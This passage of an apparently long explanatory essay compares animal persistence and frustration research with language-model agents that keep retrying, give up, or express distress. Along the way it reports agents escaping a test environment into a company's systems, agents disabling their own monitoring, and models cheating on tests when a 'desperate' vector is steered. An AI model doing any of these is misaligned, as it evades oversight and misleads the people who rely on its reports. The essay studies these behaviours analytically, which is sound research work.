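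### Frustration, sequence or detection?

*How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* describes Amsel's explanation of the effect, which is based on frustration. After a few missed rewards, an animal expects frustration as well as reward, so the goal both attracts and repels it. If it keeps running and sometimes finds food, it learns to continue while frustrated. An animal that always found food never learned this, so it stops sooner when rewards end.

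E. J. Capaldi explains this persistence through memory rather than emotion. The animal remembers that its last runs failed, and learns that such failures come before food. In the runway schedule above, the rat has five strings of failures, the longest lasting three runs, and each ends in food. When extinction begins, it has therefore already learned to take a few failures in a row as a sign that food is coming, while a rat that always found food has not.

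Charles Gallistel and John Gibbon treated extinction as a problem of detecting change. An animal should stop when its recent failures would be very unlikely if the old odds still held. If each try pays with probability p, the chance of n misses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 1% when

n = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p).

| Chance that a try pays | Misses in a row needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
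| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 44 |

An animal used to being rewarded with probability 0.9 has good evidence of a change after two misses, since the chance of two misses in a row would otherwise be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An animal used to a probability of 0.1 needs about 44 misses for equally strong evidence. On this account, the second animal persists longer because it learns less from each failure, not because it is more stubborn.

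The difference looks smaller if we count missing rewards instead of unrewarded tries. Two unrewarded tries at a reward probability of 0.9 represent 1.8 expected rewards, and 44 at a probability of 0.1 represent 4.4, so a 22-fold difference in tries is about a 2.4-fold difference in rewards. If animals track rewards over time rather than tries, the effect might shrink or vanish when both groups get food equally often per minute.

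Some evidence suggests that it does. To compare constant and occasional reward at the same overall rate, an experimenter can give one group food after every 24-second signal and another group food after half of its 12-second signals. Both groups then get one reward per 24 seconds of signal. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* reports two experiments on mice with matched rates, and neither found longer persistence after occasional reward. An earlier study that used the 24- and 12-second signals did find it, but its two groups were already responding at different levels when extinction began. In these experiments food followed a signal whatever the mouse did, so the result may not carry over to lever presses or runs.

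*Affective–associative two-process theory* notes that Amsel's account doesn't explain why the effect can appear within a single animal. If a rat learns one response with constant reward and another with occasional reward, any tolerance of frustration it acquires should help it persist at both. In Capaldi's account and the detection account, each response can have its own reward history, so the rat could persist longer at one than at the other.

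An artificial learner can persist longer after occasional reward without anything like frustration. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites work by Redish and colleagues in which a simulated reinforcement learner used the time since its last reward to identify its situation. The learner extinguished more slowly after partial reinforcement because the long gaps between rewards in training resembled the start of extinction. A language-model agent usually has the same information, since its context records how long ago it last succeeded.

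### When richer reward makes behaviour more durable

Frequent reward can also make behaviour harder to disrupt. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, Nevin and Grace (2000) compare behaviour to a moving body, with the rate of responding as its velocity and resistance to disruption as its mass. This resistance grows with the amount of reward the animal has received in the setting where the behaviour occurs.

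In one of Nevin's experiments, pigeons pecked under two alternating signals. Pecking earned about 60 rewards an hour under one signal and about 20 under the other. Nevin then disrupted the pecking by giving the birds free food in the pauses between signals. Pecking always fell by a smaller proportion under the richer signal. Nevin also found that it resisted extinction better under that signal, which seems to contradict the runway results.

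Nevin and Grace reconcile the two by giving extinction a second effect. Removing the food weakens the reason to respond, but it also makes the situation look different from training, and the difference is greater if food used to come often. A simplified version, with numbers chosen only for illustration, makes the share of responding left after one session

10^(−(1 + 0.01r)/√r),

where r is the number of rewards an hour in training. The √r stands for the resistance that reward has built up, and 0.01r for the change in the situation. At 20 rewards an hour the share is 54%, and at 60 it rises to 62%, as in Nevin's pigeons. At 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, it falls back to 52%. So richer reward makes behaviour more durable up to a point, and close to continuous reward the runway effect takes over.

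Therapists have to decide which of these effects matters for their patients. Some advice based on momentum is to make rewards scarcer before stopping them, so that the unwanted behaviour is less resistant to extinction. Lambert and colleagues doubt that this is worthwhile. In their earlier trial, people who had received just one reward before extinction persisted longer, and the difference was larger when rewards had required a lot of work.

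Policy-gradient updates shrink as a habit strengthens, which gives agents something like momentum during training. This makes the habit harder to change with later training, but it doesn't determine how many times an agent with fixed weights will retry a broken command.

### What the effect predicts for agents

The simplest prediction is that an agent trained on tasks it rarely solves will persist longer on impossible tasks than an agent trained on tasks it nearly always solves. But this would work as it does in rats only if the agent both fails and succeeds within the same episode.

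Suppose an agent has up to ten attempts in each episode, and the episode ends at the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, only 0.1% of successful episodes include three or more failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, 58% do. The agent with the lower success rate is therefore often rewarded for continuing after three failures, while the other almost never is. This is close to Capaldi's account, except that the record of failures is in the agent's context instead of a rat's memory.

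Now suppose each episode allows one attempt, and the agent fails in 90% of episodes. Unlike a rat, which remembers on Tuesday that the goal box was empty on Monday, the agent starts each episode with a fresh context, so it never sees a failure followed by a success. A low success rate across tasks therefore need not teach it to persist within one.

A rat that always found food gives up fairly soon once the food stops coming, but an agent that nearly always succeeds could keep retrying for a long time. The agent has had little training in what to do after a failure, so it falls back on whatever it learned from human text or copies from its context.

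### The nearest experiment

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how consecutive failures affect a model before and after reinforcement learning. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games. In a typical game, the player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time and the hammer never works, but for a few chests the rule has changed so that only the hammer works. Every failed attempt returns the same message, "nothing".

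After k failures with the key, an ideal player should believe that the rule has changed with probability

ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ),

where ν is the share of chests with a changed rule and 0.2 is the chance that a good key fails. If ν is 5%, this belief is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer pays once the belief passes about 44%, so the ideal player tries the key twice.

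Before reinforcement learning, the models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly the ideal belief. After training, the probabilities were 10% and 77%, so the models persisted more after one failure, when persisting was the better choice, and less after two. For chests whose rule changed 30% of the time, training raised the probability of switching after one failure from 67% to 84%, so reinforcement learning did not make these models more persistent in general.

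A history of occasional reward made agents persist longer when they had hardly ever seen a player switch from the key to the hammer after two failures. In some versions, the original games showed this switch in at most one of 232 decisions. With the standard training budget, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The standard-budget runs kept using the key because the hammer had too few chances to earn a reward.

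This experiment varied how often the rules changed but kept the key's success rate at 80%, so it doesn't test the partial reinforcement effect. If a good key worked only 10% of the time, its chance of failing in the formula would rise from 0.2 to 0.9, and the ideal player would need 31 failures to become as suspicious as it was after two at the 80% rate. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters, and had no option to give up.

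### Answering and abstaining after training

More studies have measured whether training makes a model attempt questions that it should decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut the refusal rate by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, models largely went back to refusing them, with little loss of accuracy on answerable ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model, when rewarded for abstaining and for explaining what was missing, abstained more often on unanswerable questions and answered more of the others correctly.

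The lost refusals don't show that training instilled persistence, because a model that answers an unanswerable question hasn't yet failed at it and so has no string of failures to persist through. A rival explanation is that ordinary training never rewards stopping. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, cut errors on competition mathematics from 79.1% to 8.9% by giving credit for admitting defeat, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

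Once stopping earns something, rare success can teach a model to quit. Suppose a correct answer pays r, "I don't know" always pays b, and the model is right with probability p when it answers. Answering pays more on average only if

p × r > b.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this rule on school mathematics, computer code and logic puzzles. On the mathematics problems, their model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so by this rule answering and abstaining break even when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and abstaining earns about 0.7. Across all three kinds of task, no run ended with the model giving up if its success rate was above the break-even point. The model also kept trying in some runs where its success rate was slightly below that point, because the rate rose during training.

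Their logic puzzles offer a rare comparison of models with different success rates. The model could attempt a full demonstration, which earned a reward only if a checker accepted it, or give an easy verdict without proof for a smaller reward. Extra training raised the share of valid demonstrations from 66% to 77%. At a reward size where the original model stopped attempting demonstrations in all three runs, the improved model kept attempting them in all three. The model that succeeded more often was therefore more persistent, the reverse of what happens in the runway. The extra training also changed other things about the model, so the success rate may not be the only cause.

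The reward for stopping is often a by-product of the scoring scheme. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a common scheme in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0. If the probability of a correct answer is p, the average score for answering is 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. A model trained this way on tasks that it solves 10% of the time should learn to decline them. So the prediction from the runway experiments applies best to agents that gain nothing by stopping, and those agents have a reason to persist whatever their history of reward.

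### Agents that kept going

Reports on working agents document a lot of persistence but don't establish its cause. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models coding tasks and then blocked the work, for instance by making the source files read-only. In the cases that needed outside help, 98.6% of runs gathered enough evidence to show this, typically within about eight steps. Yet 33.5% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually the budget of 80 steps. Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards completion, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training. Adding a tool for requesting human help cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, so much of the persistence depended on the options available to the agents.

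OpenAI described a more serious case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, its agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

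That contrast overstates how much harder the agents tried on impossible tasks, because an agent that solves its task no longer has a reason to ask for help. Failure also wasn't the only reason agents persisted. Some continued for days after finding the correct answer because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, and a rat in extinction has no comparable theory about the experimenter.

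In October 2026, OpenAI suggested over-persistence as a possible explanation for two other incidents. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off security alerts while working on a repair, and another removed a monitoring component while moving a program to a new system. OpenAI called such over-persistence "benign" but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The account doesn't mention repeated failures in either case, so "over-persistence" may describe an agent that finished its job too single-mindedly rather than one that wouldn't stop trying.

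Gambling tasks come closer to partial reinforcement, because a slot machine pays only occasionally. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play a simulated slot machine in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* and reported that the models sometimes chased their losses, as human gamblers do. This behavior could come from text about gambling in the models' training data. To connect it with the extinction effect, an experimenter would have to give some models a machine that pays often and others one that pays rarely, then stop the payments for both groups.

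Other agents stop too early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in which they act on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the action limit. All 87 incomplete runs by Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit. The agents often reported that the case was complete, so many may have stopped because they misjudged the work as complete. Anyone who claims that reinforcement learning generally produces agents that can't stop would have to explain these runs as well.

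### A direct test

A researcher could train three copies of one model to use simulated tools. For each copy, a fifth of the tools would never work. The rest would work on 90% of calls for the first copy, 50% for the second and 10% for the third. The agent would receive a reward of 1 for success, lose 0.05 for each call, and be free to stop at any time. Because the researcher sets the odds, the copies would succeed at different rates even though their problems are equally hard.

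The best policy is to keep calling while the chance that the next call works exceeds its cost. That chance is the tool's normal success rate multiplied by the probability that it isn't broken, which falls with every failure. The best stopping points are then:

- after 2 failures, if a good tool works 90% of the time;
- after 6 failures, if it works 50% of the time;
- after 14 failures, if it works 10% of the time.

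If each call carried a penalty of 0.1 instead, the 90% tool would still be worth two tries, but the 10% tool would not be worth trying at all, since its first call has only a 0.08 probability of success. The researcher should therefore run the experiment with both penalties. If lean training made the agents persist longer under the lower penalty but give up sooner under the higher one, that would mean they had learned when persistence is worthwhile.

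After training, the researcher would give all three copies the same unfamiliar tool, which never works, and count the calls each one makes before stopping. The researcher should also test the untrained model, because training may not have changed the behavior of the copy that nearly always succeeded.

A variation would test whether the agents learn how often a tool works or learn that failures come before success. Some copies would train at the same success rates but with only one call per episode, so they would never see a failure followed by a success. If the copy with the 10% tool still persisted longest, it would have learned the tool's success rate and applied it to a new situation. If the difference disappeared, the agents in the main experiment had learned, as Capaldi's rats did, that failures come before reward.

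The researcher could also leave the weights alone and vary only the context. The context would hold a record of 30 identical tool calls, of which 27 succeeded in one version and 3 in the other. Then the tool would stop working. An agent that detects change should persist longer after the record with 3 successes, while an agent that only copies its earlier calls should persist about equally after either record.

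## Is an agent's expressed frustration like an animal's?

Some language models write increasingly despairing text when a user keeps rejecting their answers. They probably learned this pattern from human writing, and their developers' later training changed how often it appears. Amsel's theory of frustration concerns the loss of an expected reward, but the main experiments on models haven't taken a reward away. Some of these experiments found internal activity that changes with failure and can affect what a model does next, so the similarity to animal frustration may go beyond the wording.

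### The double runway

Animals go without rewards most of the time, and this doesn't usually frustrate them. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) limits the term in its title to cases where an animal had reason to expect a reward that is then missing, smaller than usual, late or out of reach. In a 1928 experiment from the psychologist Edward Tolman's laboratory, monkeys that expected a banana found lettuce instead and rejected it, although they would normally eat lettuce.

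Amsel and Roussel (1952) tested how missing an expected reward affects an animal's next action. They trained rats to run down one runway to a box of food, then down a second runway to another. Once the rats expected food in both boxes, the experimenters left the first one empty on some trials. *Avian Emotions* reports that the rats ran faster in the second runway after finding the first box empty than after finding it full. The food in the second box never changed, so it couldn't explain the difference. Amsel took the extra speed as evidence that frustration energises whatever an animal does next.

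*Avian Emotions* also describes the main objection, which is that the rats may have slowed down after the full box rather than sped up after the empty one, because a rat that has just eaten is briefly less keen to run for more. Suppose a rat runs the second runway in two seconds after an empty box and three seconds after a full one. If it would normally take three seconds, frustration made it faster, but if it would normally take two, the food made it slower.

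To measure normal running speed, an experimenter needs rats that never find food in the first box, because they don't expect food there and haven't just eaten. Allan Wagner added such a group in 1959, and it ran more slowly than rats that had just found the box unexpectedly empty. Frustration therefore seems to explain at least part of the difference. *Reexamining the frustration effect in rats* (Stout, Boughner and Papini, 2003) studied the after-effects of surprising rewards as well as surprising omissions. An unexpected pellet shouldn't frustrate a rat, so if it also changes how the rat responds next, part of the original difference may come from eating or from surprise.

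In other experiments, rats slowed down when a reward was worse than they expected. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes a 1928 study in which Elliott switched rats in a maze from bran mash to sunflower seeds, which they liked less. They then ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received seeds. Crespi found a similar drop in speed when he reduced the amount of food given to rats in a runway. Both findings fit Skinner's view that frustration interferes with responding.

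These results may be compatible. Elliott's and Crespi's rats slowed down on the way to the disappointing food, while Amsel and Roussel's rats sped up on the way to food that had not changed. Green and colleagues suggest that frustration helps an animal give up on one reward and pursue others, which would produce both effects.

Unlike other animals, people can say how frustrated they are. Green and colleagues describe experiments in which people unexpectedly lost money on a rigged task while researchers recorded their brain waves. A stronger signal in one frequency band after a loss went with faster responses on the next trial but less reported frustration. People's reports of frustration may therefore be a poor guide to how vigorously they respond, and researchers who study frustration in language models have mostly measured the words the models produce.

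### Eight turns of rejection

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models from seven families. They gave each model a question and rejected every answer, often with a neutral message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Some questions were number puzzles with no solution. Others were ordinary requests or simple factual questions, such as the capital of France. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. A mild apology scored 1 or 2, strong negative emotion started at 5, and 9 or 10 meant a breakdown, sometimes an incoherent one. A second model re-scored a sample of 260 responses and came within one point of the first rating for 78% of them.

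Google's open model Gemma 27B scored highest. On the impossible puzzles, its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations reached at least 5. Every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families reached that score in fewer than 1% of conversations. Gemma wrote about struggling and taking deep breaths, and Gemini called its own work inexcusable. Claude wrote an occasional "ugh" at most, and GPT-5.2 and OLMo stayed almost entirely technical.

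The large differences between models are a problem for the analogy. Extinction looks much the same in rats, fish and honeybees. If despairing text were a general result of learning from rewards and then failing, we would expect most models trained with reinforcement learning to produce it, but most of those that Soligo and colleagues tested produced hardly any.

They then looked for the stage of training where the families diverge by comparing post-trained models with base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. A base model isn't trained to hold a conversation, so they gave it the start of a reply to continue. They took 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, cut them off either 20 tokens in or at the first emotional words, and had Claude paraphrase the fragments to remove Gemma's style. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo each continued every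 fragment 50 times.

The three base models expressed fairly similar levels of frustration, with average scores at or below 1.5 on the puzzles and from 1.5 to 2.3 on the text questions. Post-training raised expressed frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. Post-trained Gemma scored 5 or more in 6% of its continuations from the fragments that stopped after 20 tokens, compared with 2% for base Gemma and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

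This is good evidence that post-training matters, though the method may exaggerate the gap between families. Every fragment came from a conversation with Gemma, and paraphrasing may not have removed everything typical of Gemma. Soligo and colleagues also had no access to the developers' intermediate versions, so they couldn't tell which part of post-training made the difference.

### What does a rejection take away?

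None of these tests withdrew a trained reward. The rejection was a line of text, and the model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The user also rejected the first answer, so the model never had a run of successes in the conversation to lose. A comparable rat would hear a buzzer after every lever press in a box that has never delivered food.

The model might still expect to succeed because it solved many similar tasks in training. But when a user rejects "Paris" as the capital of France, the model hasn't failed at anything. A training program that checked the answer would still reward it.

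The time course doesn't fit a simple version of Amsel's theory either. In the value rule used earlier, the expectation V starts at 1 and loses a fifth of its value with each missing reward. Disappointment is therefore greatest at the first omission and falls to 0.21 by the eighth. Gemma's expressed frustration instead rose with each rejection.

Perhaps frustration builds up instead of following the latest disappointment. Suppose that nine-tenths of it carries over from one turn to the next, and each omission adds the remaining expectation:

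F ← 0.9F + V.

F is then 1 after the first omission, peaks at about 2.7 after the sixth, and falls to 1.1 by the twentieth because the animal has stopped expecting the reward. Slower learning or a longer carry-over would delay the peak, so a steady rise over eight turns doesn't rule this out. A rise that continued for much longer would need something to maintain the expectation.

Fixed weights could keep each rejection unexpected, since a deployed model can't unlearn an expectation stored in them. But the model also reads the conversation, and after 19 rejections the twentieth is easy to predict. Researchers could check this by measuring the probability the model assigns to the user's next rejection. If the expressed despair grows while the rejections become more predictable, surprise isn't driving it.

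A simpler explanation for the rise is that the model imitates human writing. In novels and bug reports, people are usually more upset by their tenth failure than by their first. If a model has learned to continue such documents, its text would become more despairing as failures accumulate, even with no reward involved.

### Twenty turns and a shutdown command

In *Gemma Gets Help*, Shah and Africa (2026) extended the rejections to 20 turns. Gemma's average score rose from about 1 to 8 on maths puzzles and reached 7.2 on ordinary requests. They also told Gemma in its standing instructions that it could use a command to delete itself if it got too frustrated. By the twentieth turn, it had written the command in 49% of the puzzle conversations and 36% of the ordinary ones. It almost never wrote the command in a matched control where the user accepted each answer and moved on.

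The 49% is a total over 20 turns. If the chance of writing the command were the same on each turn, it would only need to be about 3.3%, since 1 − 0.967²⁰ is about 0.49. The average score of 8 covers only the conversations that were still going, because those that ended this way dropped out.

The matched control shows that rejection matters, but it doesn't show that frustration led Gemma to use the command. The instructions had already named an emotion and supplied a dramatic response to it. A model that treats them as part of a scene would use the command after many rejections because it fits the scene there. A researcher could test this by describing the same command neutrally, for example as a way to close a task that can't be solved. If Gemma used it just as often and wrote calmly, despair wouldn't be needed to explain the choice.

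Gemma's use of the command superficially resembles the escape that *Avian Emotions* lists among the effects of a missed reward in rodents. An experimenter can test whether an animal escapes more often because escaping ends something unpleasant. That test wasn't possible with Gemma, which could use the command only once and had never experienced its effect.

The wording in the late turns also suggests a change of character, to something that sounds more like a machine in a story than a person who has run out of patience. Shah and Africa report that Gemma stopped writing in the first person, called itself "this unit" and treated its deletion as a procedure. Sometimes it wrote that it was certain it was being tested.

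Shah and Africa next tested whether reading its own distressed replies was making Gemma's distress worse. They took conversations that had reached a score of at least 6 by the fifth or tenth turn, rewrote all of Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone and resumed the rejections. The score returned to 5 or more within five to seven turns. Rewriting the replies as cheerful self-encouragement had a similar result, except that Gemma's new replies sometimes included a question about why it was being told it was wrong if it had been calm all along. Shah and Africa describe the frustration as a policy that the model runs whenever a user keeps rejecting its answers, and conclude that it isn't stored in the conversation history.

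The rebound shows that Gemma can produce distressed words without its own earlier ones in the context, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But the user's rejections were still in the context. If distress depended only on the number of rejections, the score should have jumped back almost at once, because the rewritten conversations already contained several. Instead, the rebound took about as long as the original rise in the tests by Soligo and colleagues, which suggests that Gemma's earlier words do contribute. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and it doesn't explain why distress rebounded fastest after the most thorough rewrites. A researcher could separate the two influences by also doing the reverse, keeping Gemma's distressed replies and replacing the rejections with neutral messages.

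### How long does it last?

Amsel and Roussel measured frustration in the runway after the empty box, so they could detect it only if it lasted that long. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, made a comparable measurement on Gemma by ending every conversation with the same neutral turn. Gemma's expressed frustration built up during the rejections, then fell to near zero on that turn.

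They also compared each set of rejections with control conversations that had the same tasks and number of turns but no rejections. On ordinary requests, the average frustration score was 4.58 after four rejections and 0.33 in the control. On impossible puzzles, it was 5.83 with rejections and 3.08 in the control. More than half of the frustration expressed on the puzzles therefore appeared without rejections, so a study that reported only the 5.83 would overstate the effect of rejection.

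One measure did stay raised after the neutral turn. Jhaveri and colleagues gave Gemma a standard psychological questionnaire about negative feelings, and its answers remained more negative than in the control. But the whole conversation, including seven rejections, was still in Gemma's context. Anyone who read that transcript might guess that the one being rejected felt bad, and Gemma's answers could reflect the same guess.

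Some effects of frustration continue after the frustrating event ends, both in people's brains and in what people report. Green and colleagues describe research in which changes in the connections between brain regions continued into the recovery period. Deleting the failures from a language model's context removes their effect completely, so the model needs no recovery period.

### The "desperate" vector

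Researchers can measure a model's internal activity as well as its words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises work by Sofroniew and colleagues on the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which characters experience each of 171 listed emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity. They compared averages, much as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did to measure "task badness". This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the model's internal activity. The vector for "desperate" is the average activity on stories about desperation minus the average on stories about the other emotions. Adding a vector to the activity while the model is working is called steering.

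One test used a coding task with a speed requirement that no honest solution could meet. Activity of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the task. It subsided once the shortcut had passed the tests. Steering with this vector made such cheating more common, while steering with the "calm" vector made it rarer, so the activity influences the model's behavior rather than just reflecting the text.

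The steering tests also showed that this activity can affect the model's behavior without being visible in its words. When Sofroniew and colleagues reduced "calm", the model cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but in some cases its reasoning looked composed and methodical.

The desperation reading rises after failure, as we might expect of frustration, but it also rises when nothing has failed and no reward is missing. It rose during a long coding session when the model noticed how much of its token budget it had used, and again when the model read emails in which an executive begged a colleague to keep an affair secret.

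Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors as local. They mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is processing or about to write, and they don't track Claude's emotional state over time. If Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own when the story ends.

A local representation can still have a lasting effect, because the failures stay in the context and the model can infer the same emotion from them at every step. An agent that has failed 20 times might show a high "desperate" reading for hours, but only because it keeps rereading the failures, so a change of subject could end it immediately.

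### Whose frustration is it?

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that these vectors may be closer to beliefs about emotions than to emotions. The model uses the same vectors for itself, for the user and for characters in a story. Similarly, a person can think a friend is upset while feeling fine, and an actor can keep track of an injured character's pain without being in pain. Williams accepts that human brains probably reuse some machinery in this way too, and that another part of the model could mark an emotion as the model's own, but nobody has found such a part.

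*World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that averages of static word vectors were enough to identify emotions in text, even in comments that contained no emotion words or synonyms. These vectors give each word a fixed set of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. A story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest is easy to classify as desperate from its vocabulary alone. A vector that picks out desperate stories may therefore reflect little more than which words tend to appear together.

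Word associations alone don't explain the steering results, because a record of which words go together can't take actions such as cheating on a test. But steering could work partly through association. If the vector makes the model continue the text like a story about a desperate person, cutting corners is a likely next event.

Results for Gemma make it even harder to speak of a single state. Jhaveri and colleagues used several measures, including the judge's score, internal readings of frustration and desperation, and the questionnaire. All of them moved towards distress, but which setting was worst depended on the measure. The judge rated the puzzle conversations as highly frustrated, while the internal frustration reading hardly moved there. The internal readings helped predict whether Gemma would soon break a rule, but the judge's score didn't. Steering Gemma with desperation didn't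 increase rule-breaking, although the change they made was small.

Williams points to a test that doesn't depend on emotional words. Experimenters train an animal to approach one signal for a reward and avoid another that predicts a punishment. Then they present a signal halfway between the two. Animals in a bad state are more likely to treat it as the punishment signal. None of the three main studies Williams reviewed tested language models for this bias.

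The test would be easy to adapt for an agent. After failing repeatedly at one task, the agent would start an unrelated one and receive an ambiguous message, such as a warning that may or may not indicate a fault. If the earlier failures made the agent more likely to assume a fault, they would have affected its judgement as well as its tone. The researcher would need to make the two tasks very different, because repeated failures with the same software are a good reason to suspect that software.

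### Imitation of human writing

The first evidence that agents may be imitating frustration comes from base models, which have learned only to predict text. In the study by Soligo and colleagues, some of their continuations were strongly distressed, including 14% of OLMo's on text questions. Those continuations began from the first emotional words, so the models were continuing an emotional passage that had already started, as pretraining teaches them to do.

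*The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models with a vector for pain as they continued a neutral prompt ending in "I feel:". At moderate strength, many wrote in the first person about being a failure, a loser or worthless. Base models did this too, but sometimes insulted "you" instead. The models rarely mentioned their bodies, though much human writing about pain concerns injuries.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) counted self-critical words, such as "guilty" or "worthless", in a similar test. No completions contained them without steering. As the strength of the pain vector increased, they appeared in 3, then 9, then all 10 of 10 completions. None of the 160 completions in the whole test, which also covered other vectors, mentioned physical pain. In 6 of the 10 completions at the highest strength, the self-critical words were in a list that the model had written, like the options in a multiple-choice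 question ("a) Guilty b) Happy").

The vector had made guilt a more likely topic, and the model produced this list, a quiz about feelings in which guilt comes up. Writing such a quiz doesn't require having feelings. The same could be true of the longer laments, though it is less obvious there.

Imitation of people explains the wording and the way the despair escalates. It also predicts that a model will sound more upset when something reliable breaks than when something has never worked, because people do. Amsel's theory makes the same prediction, so observing this pattern in an agent would not distinguish the theory from imitation.

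What imitation doesn't explain is why Gemma despairs and Qwen doesn't, given that their base models are similar.

### The assistant character

Post-training is the obvious explanation for that difference. Developers use it to teach a model to play an assistant, but they can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation. Anthropic suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. The emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from pretraining, but post-training made some, such as "broody" and "gloomy", more active and "exasperated" less active.

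On this account, Gemma's assistant is a character who takes rejection badly. Training that rewarded warm, effusive apologies might produce such a character by accident, since repeated mistakes call for stronger apologies. This is a guess, because Gemma's training data isn't public. But a small amount of further training almost eliminated Gemma's distressed responses, as we would expect if they depended on a style of playing the assistant that training can change.

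Post-training usually also includes reinforcement learning, so the comparison between base and post-trained models can't separate the character from the history of rewards.

### A history of rewards

The best evidence that rewards themselves can link failure to distress comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained small models to move through an emoji maze. According to their summary, *How's it going*, they chose emoji with no particular emotional associations. A ruler brought a reward and a card index brought a punishment. Swapping the emoji changed the results little, so the meaning of the pictures wasn't responsible.

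After training, the researchers found one vector for moves that led to reward and another, pointing in nearly the opposite direction, for moves that led to punishment. The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it lined up with negative emotions. Steering models with it on ordinary questions made them less confident, and they refused more requests and got caught in loops of doubting and restarting their reasoning. These loops look a lot like the output of a stuck agent.

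The steering also worked on models that had never seen the maze, even those that had only been through pretraining, so the direction existed before the maze training. Reinforcement learning had linked the punished moves to a representation of things going badly that the models probably learned from human text. If this happens in larger models too, imitation and reward history are compatible explanations, because rewards would teach a model when to use what it has learned by imitation.

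Williams doubts that this direction represents anything like feeling bad. It seems to estimate how well the task is going, and a chess player can know that a game is going badly without being upset. The card index in the maze was also always bad, so Han, Chalmers and Izmailov didn't take away a reward that the model had learned to expect, as Amsel did with his rats. They found a representation of bad outcomes, but frustration is a reaction to one kind of bad outcome, the absence of an expected reward.

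Their neutral emoji could make a proper test possible, because they keep human stories out of the experiment. A researcher could train two copies of a model on a double runway made of symbols. The first symbol would nearly always bring a reward for the first copy and never for the second, while the second stage would bring both the same reward. Then, with the weights fixed, both copies would read the same record, in which the first symbol brought no reward, and begin the second stage. The second copy would correspond to Wagner's control group.

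If the first copy tried harder in the second stage, or showed a stronger internal reading of frustration, only its reward history could explain the difference, since both copies would have read the same text. The second stage would have to let effort vary, such as by letting the model choose how many moves to spend looking for a larger reward. Without such an experiment, reward history remains a plausible contributor to expressed frustration, while imitation and post-training have direct evidence.

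### Reports on newer models

Some system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks, now cover distress. Soligo and colleagues cite two. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the model using an emoticon of a person flipping a table when it was frustrated. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports signs of distress in the model's text and internal activity when its reasoning was in conflict. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on distress after failed tasks and the behaviour it drives, and another on apparent emotion during training.

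The later Claude Opus 5 raised no acute welfare concerns, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a commentary on its system card. But Mowshowitz warns that this judgement rests on test questions, and the model seems to have become better at giving the right answers to them. A rejection test is easy to recognise, since few real users reject 20 answers in a row without explaining what is wrong.

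Ordinary agent work would be a more natural place to look. Jhaveri and colleagues list one such study, by the evaluation group METR, which recorded distressed wording during agents' tasks but didn't show that it affected their behaviour. Calm wording is equally hard to interpret, because training a model to sound composed will lower its distress scores from a judge that reads only the text, whether or not the model's internal activity has changed.

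## Does failure make animals and agents aggressive?

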